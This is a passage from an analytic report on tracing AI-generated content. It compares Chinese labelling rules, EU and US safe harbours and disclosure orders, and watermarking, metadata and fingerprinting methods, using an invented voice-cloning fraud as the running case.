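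Platforms also mistake human work for AI output. Writers on the social network Rednote complain that it has flagged text they wrote themselves, and some digital artists now livestream their drawing to prove that they did it by hand. OCPL suggests that such errors push honest users to avoid detection with the same tricks as dishonest ones. The national standard sets no minimum accuracy for detectors, and Yu confirms that the system does not require platforms to detect AI content, because many lack the ability.

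The volume of content makes thorough policing unlikely. People upload more than 130 million videos a day to Chinese sites. In one two-month campaign, the regulator removed 960,000 problematic items, not all of them unlabelled AI content. In June 2026, after a further campaign had begun, Qian still found many obviously synthetic videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat. She concludes that regulators use repeated campaigns to keep violations within a tolerable range, rather than aiming for full compliance.

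*人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a campaign against misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed more than 6 million items by the end of its first phase in July. At the end of October the two registers together had 2,200 entries. Some of the 14,000 products may have been registered, and others may not have needed to be, but the comparison suggests that a large part of the market operates outside the registers.

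Individual platforms sometimes do more than the law requires. Between January and April 2026, Rednote dealt with over a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts that AI ran automatically. OCPL attributes this effort to Rednote's business, which depends on users believing that they are talking to other people. A platform that earns its money from the volume of traffic has less reason to remove such accounts.

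The police do most of the enforcement against users, and they pursue people for fake news rather than for missing labels. According to OCPL, it is unclear how the police and the internet regulator pass cases to each other. A tracing system needs that handover to work, because the police need records held by companies that the regulator supervises.

### The same fraud in China

Suppose the developer, the reseller and the dubbing tool in the invented case are all Chinese and follow the rules. The user signs up with a phone number and uploads a sample of the director's voice. The tool must prompt the user to tell the director and get the director's separate consent, but it doesn't have to see proof of that consent. The downloaded recording includes a spoken notice or the Morse rhythm.

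The spoken notice gives the accounts clerk a chance to spot the fraud, which the builder's hidden mark under EU law does not. An urgent order from the "director" is unlikely to succeed if it opens with a voice saying that the content is AI-generated. But a fraudster can cut off the notice in any audio editor, or ask for a version without it. If the fraudster asks for such a version, the builder must keep the recipient's details for six months, so a fraud discovered in the sixth week would still be traceable.

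The trace is strongest if the fraudster sent the recording as a file and its metadata survived. If the metadata identifies the dubbing tool, the police need only ask the tool's builder for the phone number and the phone company for the subscriber, even if the reseller has gone out of business. If the metadata identifies the developer instead, the police could ask each registered application that displays the developer's filing number. This would be slow with 300 applications behind one reseller, but it would not depend on the reseller's records.

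None of this works if the clerk heard the recording over the phone, because the metadata never reached the company. A watermark might have survived the call, but Chinese law only encourages the developer or builder to add one. The company would not know which service to ask. The police could send the director's name and the wording of the order to every registered voice service, all of which have to cooperate. One of them might still have the text in its logs, but tracing the phone call would probably be quicker.

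The name at the end might still be wrong, since the SIM card may be registered to someone who sold it. A fraudster who planned ahead would also avoid the registered services. ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0, for example, adds no watermark by default in its version for users abroad, and OCPL notes that people in China can reach that version through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. A fraudster could look for a foreign voice service that works the same way, and the police would then have only the records its operator chose to keep.

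## The view that users should be identified only when someone has a claim

In China, the builder of the dubbing tool would have to verify all 40,000 of its users so that the police could find the one who committed fraud. Under the opposite view, no company should have to identify its users in advance. Each company would keep the records it needs to run its service and hand over the relevant ones when a court, an authority or a victim showed a good reason for needing them.

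The main argument for this view is that most users do no harm. Suppose ten of the 40,000 commit fraud in a year. With identity checks, the other 39,990 would also have to hand over their details, and the builder would have to protect everyone's details from thieves. The builder may not need these checks to catch the ten, because it has its own reasons to keep payment details and network addresses. ElevenLabs traced the New Hampshire robocall to an account even though it had no general duty to identify its customers.

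Supporters also want someone independent to examine a claim before a user's name is disclosed. A director whose voice a fraudster has cloned should easily convince a judge, but a politician who wants to know who made an unflattering cartoon should not. If officials can look up names in a register, they can identify users without this check.

### Safe harbours for other people's content

Internet companies have worked under rules like these for a quarter of a century. A safe harbour protects a company from liability for what others do through its service, so the company has little legal reason to find out who they are. The EU's safe harbours are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces:

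- Article 4 protects a "mere conduit", such as an internet provider, if it doesn't start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change what it contains.
- Article 5 protects caching, the temporary storage of copies to speed up delivery.
- Article 6 protects hosting, such as a social network's storage of posts, if the host doesn't know that the content is illegal or removes it quickly after finding out.

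Article 8 forbids any general duty on these services to monitor what passes through them or to look for illegal activity. When legislators adopted the first version of the rules in 2000, they wanted to stop national laws from making online services vet everything users uploaded (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026, *When Hosting Becomes Doing*).

The American rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is broader. It does not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", as quoted in the American magazine Reason. This protection generally continues even after a victim complains. It doesn't cover copyright, which has a separate safe harbour under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), with a notice-and-removal system like the European one.

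### How a victim gets a name

A company that isn't liable for a user's conduct may still have to reveal who the user is. The table compares three ways of getting a user's name.

| Route | Who asks | What they must show | What the company must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order that meets Article 10 of the DSA | A court or authority | A legal basis, reasons, and enough detail to identify the user | Information it has already collected for its service and controls |
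| Subpoena under section 512(h) of the DMCA | A copyright owner, through a court clerk | A notice of the infringement and a sworn statement of purpose | Details that identify the alleged infringer, if it has them |
| *Norwich Pharmacal* order in England | A victim, through a judge | An arguable wrong, a need for the information, and the company's involvement | What the judge considers necessary, often a name and address |

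Article 10 sets conditions for orders that courts and authorities issue under other laws, but doesn't itself give anyone the power to demand a name. The service must tell the user about the order by the time it complies, unless national procedural law provides otherwise.

The DMCA subpoena can be quick because a clerk issues it without a judge weighing the claim. But it only helps copyright owners, and a person's voice is not a copyrighted work, so the director in the invented case could not use it. A singer whose recording a user had copied could try it. In *RIAA v. Verizon* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the subpoena can't be used against a company that only carries data, so it might not work against a gateway that stores nothing either. For other wrongs, an American victim can usually sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to whoever has the records.

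The English order takes its name from a 1973 judgment of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Norwich Pharmacal held a patent on a drug used in animal feed, and other firms were importing the drug without a licence. The customs authority knew their names but would not reveal them. The Lords held that someone who innocently becomes involved in another person's wrongdoing, and so facilitates it, must help the victim by disclosing who the wrongdoer is. An AI company that made a recording for a fraudster fits this description fairly well, and the order is available whether or not the company qualifies for a safe harbour. The victim normally pays the company's costs. Since 2022, English court rules have allowed claimants to serve such applications on companies abroad, though a foreign company with no business in England might ignore the order.

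All three routes work only if records exist. A builder that lets people in without an account and deletes its logs every night can reply to every order that it has no records. On this view the builder has done nothing wrong, yet a careful fraudster would look for such a service. An order under Article 10 must also contain enough information to identify the user, such as an account name. A victim who has only an audio file can't supply that, so somebody must first trace the file to a service through a mark or a search of the logs.

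In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call court processes "overwhelmingly inadequate" for finding the person liable for an AI agent's actions. They propose registering each agent and tying it to a legally responsible person before it acts. Their main concern is agents from different organisations that deal with each other faster than any court could follow. Their argument is weaker for a dubbing tool, where one person asked for one file. They are also promoting their own architecture, and they list its empirical validation as an open question.

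### Whether a model's output is someone else's content

The safe harbours apply only to content that comes from someone else. A person who posts a recording on a social network supplies the recording, whereas a user of the dubbing tool supplies a sentence and a voice sample, from which the model produces a new recording.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, agrees that it would not protect the company behind a chatbot, Reason reports, though his view does not bind courts. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in a remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, which is also not binding, saying that AI-generated content goes beyond picking out or digesting what others have written, according to GZERO Media.

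The law firm Crowell & Moring argues the opposite, comparing a content-neutral system to a pipe that carries users' information. It cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for an algorithm that recommended terrorist content. The comparison is weak because the Court was interpreting an anti-terrorism law rather than Section 230, and Twitter's algorithm passed on posts that users had written. AI companies may also argue that chatbots only "remix" their training data. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, counters that this argument should fail if a false claim did not exist before the chatbot made it.

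One federal judge in California came close to the question on 24 March 2026 in two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. He did apply it in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by the scammers. The *Bouck* victims still lost, because the judge held in June that federal securities law barred their state-law claims if Meta had helped make false statements that led people to buy shares. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the March ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 covers verbatim copies of what the user supplied but not newly generated material.

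The dubbing tool falls between these cases. The user wrote the false order, and the tool added the director's voice. The tool's builder could argue that the lie was the user's, as in *Suddeth*. But the clerk would probably not have obeyed the same order emailed by a stranger, so the voice the tool added probably made the lie believable. American courts have become less willing to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), though that only lets the case continue.

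German courts have treated AI output as a company's own statement. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from linking a publishing house to subscription scams. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically and should be liable only after learning of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the summary made claims that did not appear in the search results and only Google could influence the algorithms.

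The Munich court found no obstacle in the DSA, partly because Article 6(4) lets courts order a service to stop a violation even where the safe harbour applies. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether Article 6 could protect Google from a claim for damages. It is also provisional, and Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management. TCI Law warns that an AI that avoided all negative statements would be useless to someone asking whether an email is a scam. It also notes that the disputed claims disappeared after the publisher's warning letter, which suggests that a duty to correct outputs once notified could work.

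Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar conclusions under different laws. The Hamm ruling is the most relevant to application builders. A chatbot on a beauty clinic's website had falsely described the clinic's two doctors as specialists. The court held the doctors responsible and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

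The European Commission avoided the question when it regulated ChatGPT under the DSA at the end of August 2026. It designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that covers finding information on the web but may leave out ordinary conversation. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), calling it an online platform instead would have implied that the model's answers were third-party material and given OpenAI an argument for a safe harbour. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a case about Google's chatbot on which its Advocate General gave an opinion on 3 November (Szpunar, 2026). But that case concerns the rights of press publishers, not safe harbours.

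### The reseller's better claim

A developer whose model writes the output has the weakest claim to a safe harbour, and a builder that offers the output as its own product has a claim that is not much stronger. A reseller that forwards requests unchanged looks more like an internet provider, though none of these rulings concerned such a reseller. It would still have to satisfy Article 4, which covers information "provided by a recipient of the service". The prompt fits this wording because the reseller's customer sends it, but the answer comes from the developer, the reseller's supplier. A gateway that chooses which model receives a request may also be choosing the receiver, and one that adds instructions changes the content. Resellers that secretly swap models would struggle to claim neutrality.

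Neutrality has become harder for hosts to show. Baneke and colleagues review two judgments from the summer of 2026 in which the Court of Justice narrowed the hosting exemption. A host can lose the exemption by using algorithms that determine which user information it broadcasts. Google could not rely on it for YouTube channels with which it shared revenue after examining their content. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of collateral damage to free expression in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (Schmon, 2026). Checking customers' identities doesn't involve examining their content, and Article 7 protects services that investigate illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A reseller would run a greater risk of losing the exemption if it took a share of a builder's revenue after reviewing its product.

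A company that loses a safe harbour is exposed to claims over outputs and may start checking its users to protect itself, even though the loss doesn't oblige it to identify anyone. Supporters who want to avoid that would need a new safe harbour for AI companies, which legislators could make conditional on keeping certain records and answering orders promptly. Like existing safe harbours, it wouldn't remove other duties, such as the builder's duty to mark outputs under the AI Act.

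### Marketplaces and the Russmedia judgment

EU law already makes exceptions to the principle of waiting for a claim. Article 30 of the DSA requires online marketplaces to identify traders before letting them sell to consumers in the EU. The marketplace must collect each trader's name, address, phone number, email address, payment account details and a copy of an identity document, along with any trade register number and a promise to offer only lawful products. It must make best efforts to check these details, for example in official databases, and suspend traders who fail to correct them. Shoppers can see the contact details but not the identity document or payment account. The marketplace must keep the file for six months after the contract ends and then delete it.

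Article 30 requires marketplaces to identify sellers. If a marketplace sold the dubbing tool to consumers, it would have to identify the tool's builder but none of the 40,000 users. Article 29 exempts small marketplaces, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets.

The second exception comes from data protection law and can apply to ordinary users. In August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely said a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies stayed up on other sites. A court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court overturned the award because Russmedia was only a host. A higher court then asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

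In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2 December 2025), the CJEU ruled that Russmedia was responsible for the personal data in advertisements on its marketplace, because the advertisement at issue reached the public only through that marketplace. Under the ruling, a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person concerned has given explicit consent or another legal exception applies. It must also take measures against copying, and it cannot rely on the safe harbour to excuse a breach of any of these duties.

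The Court was particularly concerned about sites that let people advertise anonymously. *CJEU Case C-492/23*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), quotes a passage calling the risk to the victim "very high" on such sites if the advertiser is someone other than the victim. For posts that may contain sensitive data, operators must now establish the user's identity and contact details, according to Heise's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ*. The judgment doesn't state how long operators must keep this information.

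Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches beyond Russmedia. The technology blog Techdirt's claim that it makes it impossible to run a site with user content lawfully in the EU (*EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible*, 2025) looks too strong, at least until courts apply the judgment to other kinds of site. Woods (2025) notes that others question whether it applies to different situations. Reed Smith suggests that a platform may not share responsibility if its terms of use give it narrower rights over users' content than the very broad rights Russmedia had. Baneke and colleagues point out that the safe harbour remains available for claims outside data protection.

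An AI service that generated sexual images of real people and published them in a public gallery would be in a similar position to Russmedia, and might have to check identities before publication. The dubbing tool is less similar because it gives the file to the user and publishes nothing. The director's voice is personal data, but EU law treats a voice as sensitive biometric data only if a company processes it to identify someone uniquely, which is not usually the purpose of cloning a voice. Data about health or sex life is also sensitive, but an order to transfer money reveals nothing about either.

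### Making a company pay if it can't name its supplier

The law can also leave record-keeping to companies and make them pay when nobody can find the responsible party, as the EU's new Product Liability Directive does for suppliers. The corrected text of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if customers only use it online, and it treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer.

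An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, who could be the developer of the model in a builder's application. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, and that might be a European reseller that first brings an American model onto the EU market.

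Article 8(3) covers distributors, companies further along the chain that neither made nor imported the product. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, the injured person may ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within one month is liable for the damage. It can avoid this liability by keeping invoices that show who supplied the product.

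The one-month rule gives every company a reason to know who sold it the product. Tracing a fraudster, however, requires knowing whom each company sold to. The rule would therefore help a victim who knows the application find the developer behind it, but it would not help anyone trace a user from the developer.

The disclosure rules may help more. Under Article 9, someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to produce relevant evidence it has. If the defendant fails to do so, Article 10 lets the court presume that the product was defective. A third party's misconduct doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a builder with a defective product couldn't escape liability by blaming the user.

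The main weakness of the European Union's directive for AI traceability is the harm it leaves out. People, but not companies, can claim compensation under it for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Property used only for work doesn't count, nor does data used for work. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim. Under Recital 13, information is not a product, so the content of a media file falls outside the rules. Most harms that make people want to trace an AI output, such as fraud, fake sexual images and false statements about a person, are largely outside the directive, so victims would have to rely on national law.

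Legislators could write a similar rule for identifying users. Suppose one recording in 100,000 causes a loss of €50,000, and the builder must pay if it can't name the person who made the recording. A builder with no records would face an expected cost of 50 cents per recording, so it would probably start keeping some. Each builder could choose its own method, and a service that only translates menus might reasonably keep no records. The rule would not influence a company too small to pay €50,000 unless the company also had to carry insurance.

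### Garcia v. Character Technologies and suing the supplier

If victims can sue the developer of the underlying model, the developer has a reason to ask its customers for better records. The best-known American case on suing a supplier ended before any court decided whether victims can do so. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let nearly all the claims go ahead. They included the claim that the chatbot's design was defective, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The companies had not shown at that early stage that free-speech protections barred the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025).

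The ruling also let Garcia pursue Google as a supplier of component parts. Her lawyer called this historic in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". The families' lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology at Google before they left in 2021. Fortune (2026) reported that Google re-hired both founders in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. An ordinary model developer has no such history with the builders that buy its API, but it does supply a working part of their products.

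The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The earlier ruling therefore shows that a claim against a supplier can survive an initial attempt to dismiss it, but not whether the claim would succeed. Character.AI had not relied on Section 230. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that some AI companies doubt the defence would work for chatbots.

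A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were partly to blame. A developer could therefore argue that the fraudster, the builder and the reseller share the blame, and its own records would be useful evidence of what they did.

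### The director's voice when nobody checks in advance

Suppose the defrauded company is English, discovers the fraud after five days and finds a watermark that identifies the developer. It applies for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order against the developer. It has to apply for the orders one at a time, because each answer gives it the name of the next company. If each order takes two weeks, the developer would name the reseller on day 19, the reseller would name the dubbing tool's builder on day 33, and the builder would open its records on day 47. But if every company deletes its logs after 30 days, the reseller will have deleted its logs three days before it has to answer.

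Supporters could solve part of this problem without identifying anybody in advance. A law could require a company that receives such an application to tell the next company in the chain, on the same day, to preserve its logs for the period in question. The judge could then take weeks or months to decide, and no user would be identified before the ruling. The notice would still not help if a reseller kept no logs or ignored it.

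The company would also pay its own lawyers and, normally, the costs of the three companies it asks for records. That may be worthwhile if it lost €500,000 but hardly if it lost €2,000. The police could obtain the records at no cost to the victim if they took up the case.

The victim could not get compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. The director, as a private person, could ask a court to stop the tool from imitating the voice, perhaps using reasoning like the Munich court's. Such an order would not recover the money or identify the fraudster.

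The builder, last in the chain, must hand over what it has. A payment card would give the police someone to question. If the builder asked only for an email address, supplying that address satisfies the order, and the company would need a fourth order, against the email provider.

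## Whether an output can be traced through several layers

A court can order the dubbing tool's builder to open its records only after somebody has connected the recording to the tool, or at least to the reseller or developer behind it. All five views rely on that connection. Four methods can establish it: signed metadata, a watermark that shows only that AI made the content, a watermark that carries a number, and a search through stored outputs. Not every company in the chain can use every method, and some methods fail after everyday editing.

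### Signed metadata

Under C2PA, the metadata standard that ElevenLabs supports, the company that produces a file writes a statement of the file's origin. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use the company's public key to check who signed the statement and whether the content has changed since. The next company can sign its own statement that refers to the earlier one. These statements have almost no length limit, so the developer could record the reseller's account number and the builder could add a code for the user.

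Each company that handles the file can also drop the record. If the builder's server mixes in music and saves a new file without copying the developer's statement, the statement is lost. C2PA records are as easy to lose as China's hidden labels, for instance in a screenshot or a phone call. They are harder to forge, because a fraudster can't sign a statement in ElevenLabs' name without its key. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of a file's origin, but a file without one may have lost it along the way.

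### Watermarks that show only that AI made the content

In a common kind of text watermark, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before the model picks each token, and nudges the model towards green. Someone writing without the key uses about 50% green tokens by chance. A detector that has the key counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens and calculates

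z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

For human writing, z is usually near 0 and exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. If watermarked text is 70% green, z reaches 2.33 after about 34 tokens on average.

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several such watermarks on unedited text, allowing each to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. Google's text watermark, SynthID, which steers the model's choices differently, was detected in 98.1% of marked 50-token texts and 99.3% of marked 200-token texts. OpenAI is preparing an invisible mark for ChatGPT's text in the EU, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). Builders can't add such a mark themselves, so text they buy through the API would carry it only if OpenAI marked that text too.

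For images and sound, builders can add the mark themselves. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested the image version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of change, such as cropping, rotation, compression and filters. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of marked images, and 99.72% when each change was at its most severe. A screenshot mostly resizes and recompresses an image, so this mark should usually survive one.

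Victims can now check for some of these marks themselves. OpenAI has a public page that looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks in images and audio from ChatGPT, Codex or its API. In October 2026 Google opened a site for checking content from its own AI and its partners' tools, as announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). The site covers four companies and bars bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Failing to find a mark therefore doesn't show that a person made the file. Finding one can direct the victim to a developer, but a mark that shows only whether the developer's AI made the file can't identify which account was used.

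### How many bits it takes to name someone

A watermark can instead carry a number, and the length of that number in bits determines how many accounts or users it can distinguish. A 20-bit number can distinguish 1,048,576, and each extra bit doubles that total.

| What the number identifies in the invented case | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's direct account | 10,000 | 14 |
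| The application, among the reseller's customers | 300 | 9 |
| The user, among the dubbing tool's users | 40,000 | 16 |
| Account, application and user, layer by layer | | 39 |
| Any user behind the reseller, from one shared list | 2 million | 21 |
| One request among a billion | 1 billion | 30 |

The 21-bit number is shorter, but the reseller would have to number everyone in a single list. An investigator also couldn't identify anyone from it without knowing which reseller's list to use, and adding the developer's account number brings it to 35 bits. With 39 bits, each company can number its own customers without consulting the others.

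The developer puts the mark into the output, so the builder would have to send the user's number with the request, and the reseller would have to add the application's number and forward both. Builders already send codes for end users by the same route, but these are too long for the mark, since a common type of hash has 256 bits. The companies would therefore have to agree on short numbers and keep a list matching them to accounts.

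A 30-bit request number needs no such agreement, because the developer can generate it alone, but it leads only to the reseller's account.

### What text can carry

The software can put a number into text by swapping the green and red halves whenever the bit it is encoding is 1. The detector works out which value of each bit fits the text better. A longer number leaves fewer tokens for each bit, and getting one bit wrong can mean identifying the wrong person.

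Park and colleagues spread every bit over many tokens and added an error-correcting code, which repairs some misread bits. They generated at least 3,000 texts for most settings. With the open-weight model Mistral 7B, they recovered a 16-bit number in full from 99.0% of unedited 200-token texts, a 32-bit number from 89.4% and a 48-bit number from 57.8%. At 400 tokens, roughly 300 English words, the 48-bit figure rose to 92.8%. At 100 tokens, they recovered even the 32-bit number in full only 48% of the time. The 39-bit number falls between the 32-bit and 48-bit sizes, so it could fit in a long letter but not reliably in a short email.

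Editing does more damage to longer numbers embedded in text. In tests on Llama 3, swapping one word in ten for a synonym left a 16-bit number readable in 86.0% of 200-token texts, but a 32-bit number in only 32.1%. A fraudster can also paraphrase or translate the text for free. Software that changed both wording and word order cut recovery of the 16-bit number to 49.0%, and in a separate test with Mistral, translating the text into French and back cut it to 36.6%.

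Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, got worse results with their own method and six others. They put 32 bits into answers of 250 to 350 tokens and then deleted one word in ten. Their own method, the best of the seven, read 70.7% of individual bits correctly, where guessing would get 50%. If the errors were independent, it would recover all 32 bits about once in 65,000 attempts. After GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers, accuracy was close to chance. Both they and Park and colleagues tested an older method, BiMark, and found that it almost never recovered 32 bits after light editing. The two teams' results are therefore consistent, and Park and colleagues' figures seem to reflect a better method rather than an easier test.

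A decoder also produces a number from text that contains no mark. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest reserving some bits as a check. With k check bits, a meaningless number passes about once in 2^k times. Adding nine check bits to the 39-bit identifier makes 48 bits, the size that Park and colleagues tested, but about one unmarked text in 512 would still pass.

### What images and sound can carry

Image watermarks can hold more data. The SynthID version that Gowal and colleagues tested carries 136 bits, more than three times the 39 bits the chain needs. Across the 30 kinds of change, the detector read 99.6% of the bits correctly without error correction. If errors were independent, a 39-bit number written three times into the image, with a majority vote on each bit, would be read correctly 99.8% of the time. Under the most severe combinations of changes, bit accuracy fell to 89.5%, and the same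 calculation gives only 29%. These are rough estimates, because real errors probably cluster in the most damaged images.

Other image results are similar. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) found almost no difference in how well 32-bit and 128-bit user identifiers survived standard distortions across 500 images. The 128-bit identifier has room for a user number and a timestamp.

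An image watermark can carry only a limited amount of data, because every bit needs its own area of the picture. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), a 64-bit payload gives each bit a block of 32 by 32 pixels in a small image, while a payload 256 times larger leaves each bit 2 by 2 pixels. *MetaSeal* (2025) reports that an older method, HiDDeN, correctly read 98.7% of the bits in a 32-bit message but only about half of those in a 512-bit message, which is no better than guessing.

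A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, which is too long for most watermarks. A number in a watermark will therefore usually be unsigned, so an investigator has to trust whoever could have written it. A dishonest reseller could send the developer another customer's application number, and the watermark would then identify the wrong builder.

Sound is the hardest medium to assess, and it matters most in the invented case. AudioSeal, a speech watermark, carries 16 bits in its published form, enough for the developer's account number or the dubbing tool's user number, but not both. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes passing watermarked recordings repeatedly through EnCodec, a neural codec that compresses and regenerates sound.

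| Passes through EnCodec at 24 kbps | AudioSeal: mark detected | AudioSeal: whole number read | DeltaMark: mark detected | DeltaMark: whole number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 65.0% | 99.9% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 4.0% | 94.9% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 11.2% | 0.6% | 89.3% | 24.6% |

DeltaMark is the new method from that work. With both methods, the number disappears well before the mark does, so a damaged recording may still show that AI made it but not whose account was used.

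*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that a neural codec keeps what it needs to rebuild the speech and regenerates the rest, which can disrupt a mark added after the speech was generated. *NeuMark* (2026) found that marks in the sound wave hold up well under ordinary processing but degrade severely under such codecs. Speed changes were difficult for every method. A marking system inside the speech model would hold up better, but only the company that runs the model could install it. The director's recording also went through a phone call, which adds compression and noise that the EnCodec figures don't cover.

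### Testing one key for each user

The company that runs the model could instead give each user a separate secret key and mark each output with that user's key. To trace a text, it would try every key and look for the one that matches. With 2 million users, false matches would be the main problem.

If each test has a false-positive rate α, the chance of at least one false match among N keys is at most N × α. To guarantee that this chance is at most 1% for 2 million keys, α must be no more than 0.01 / 2,000,000, or 5 in a billion. With that many keys, the 1% rate in Park and colleagues' detection tests would give about 20,000 false matches for a single human-written text, and SynthID's 0.1% rate for images would give about 2,000.

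A stricter test needs more text. For a false-positive rate of 5 in a billion, z has to reach about 5.73 instead of 2.33. If 70% of the tokens in marked text are green, reaching that threshold takes about 205 tokens on average instead of 34. Only about half of the marked texts of those lengths would pass, so a reliable trace would need longer texts.

Trying every key also takes time, and Gloaguen and colleagues note that the work doubles with each extra bit. They add that one such method, Cycle-Shift, can distinguish only as many users as the model has tokens in its vocabulary, which limits it to about 17 bits with Llama 3.1. That is roughly 130,000 users, which would be enough for the developer's 10,000 accounts or the dubbing tool's 40,000 users, but not for the reseller's 2 million.

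Narrowing the search helps more than improving the watermark. If an account number has already led to the dubbing tool, its builder needs to test only 40,000 keys, and the permitted false-positive rate rises fiftyfold to 2.5 in 10 million. The police should still want other evidence, such as a payment record or a login at the right time, before they visit anyone.

### Searching stored outputs

A company can also trace outputs without marking them, by storing each output or a fingerprint of it, which is a short list of numbers that summarises how an image looks or a voice sounds. When a victim brings a file, the company looks for the closest match in its records. Any company that sees the output can do this, including the reseller, but a developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock doesn't see it.

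Matching text against stored outputs works well even after paraphrasing, because it compares meaning rather than exact words. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) reports that searching a database of 15 million outputs found 80% to 97% of paraphrased ones, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts.

That 1% chance of a false match would be too high for accusing a person. Gowal and colleagues warn that false matches increase with the size of the database, and that storing every fingerprint is expensive, so a company needs a rule for when to delete them. Suppose the voice developer makes 20 million recordings in 30 days. Keeping the chance of a false match below 1% would require a false-match rate of 5 in 10 billion per recording, a tenth of the rate needed for 2 million keys. If a watermark also gave the minute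 of generation, the developer would have to search only about 460 recordings, and a rate of 2 in 100,000 would be low enough.

Gowal and colleagues recommend combining fingerprints and watermarks because they fail in different ways. Requiring both a correct watermark and a stored match makes it much harder to frame someone with a forged mark. But this means keeping a store of everything customers make, which conflicts with the zero-retention options that some developers sell.

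### Passing an identity along the chain

Even if a recording loses its mark, the companies behind it could still exchange compatible records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session, its own identifier. The identifier would carry or link to information such as the company running the system and any earlier incidents. It could also include the user's identity in a form that only authorities can read.

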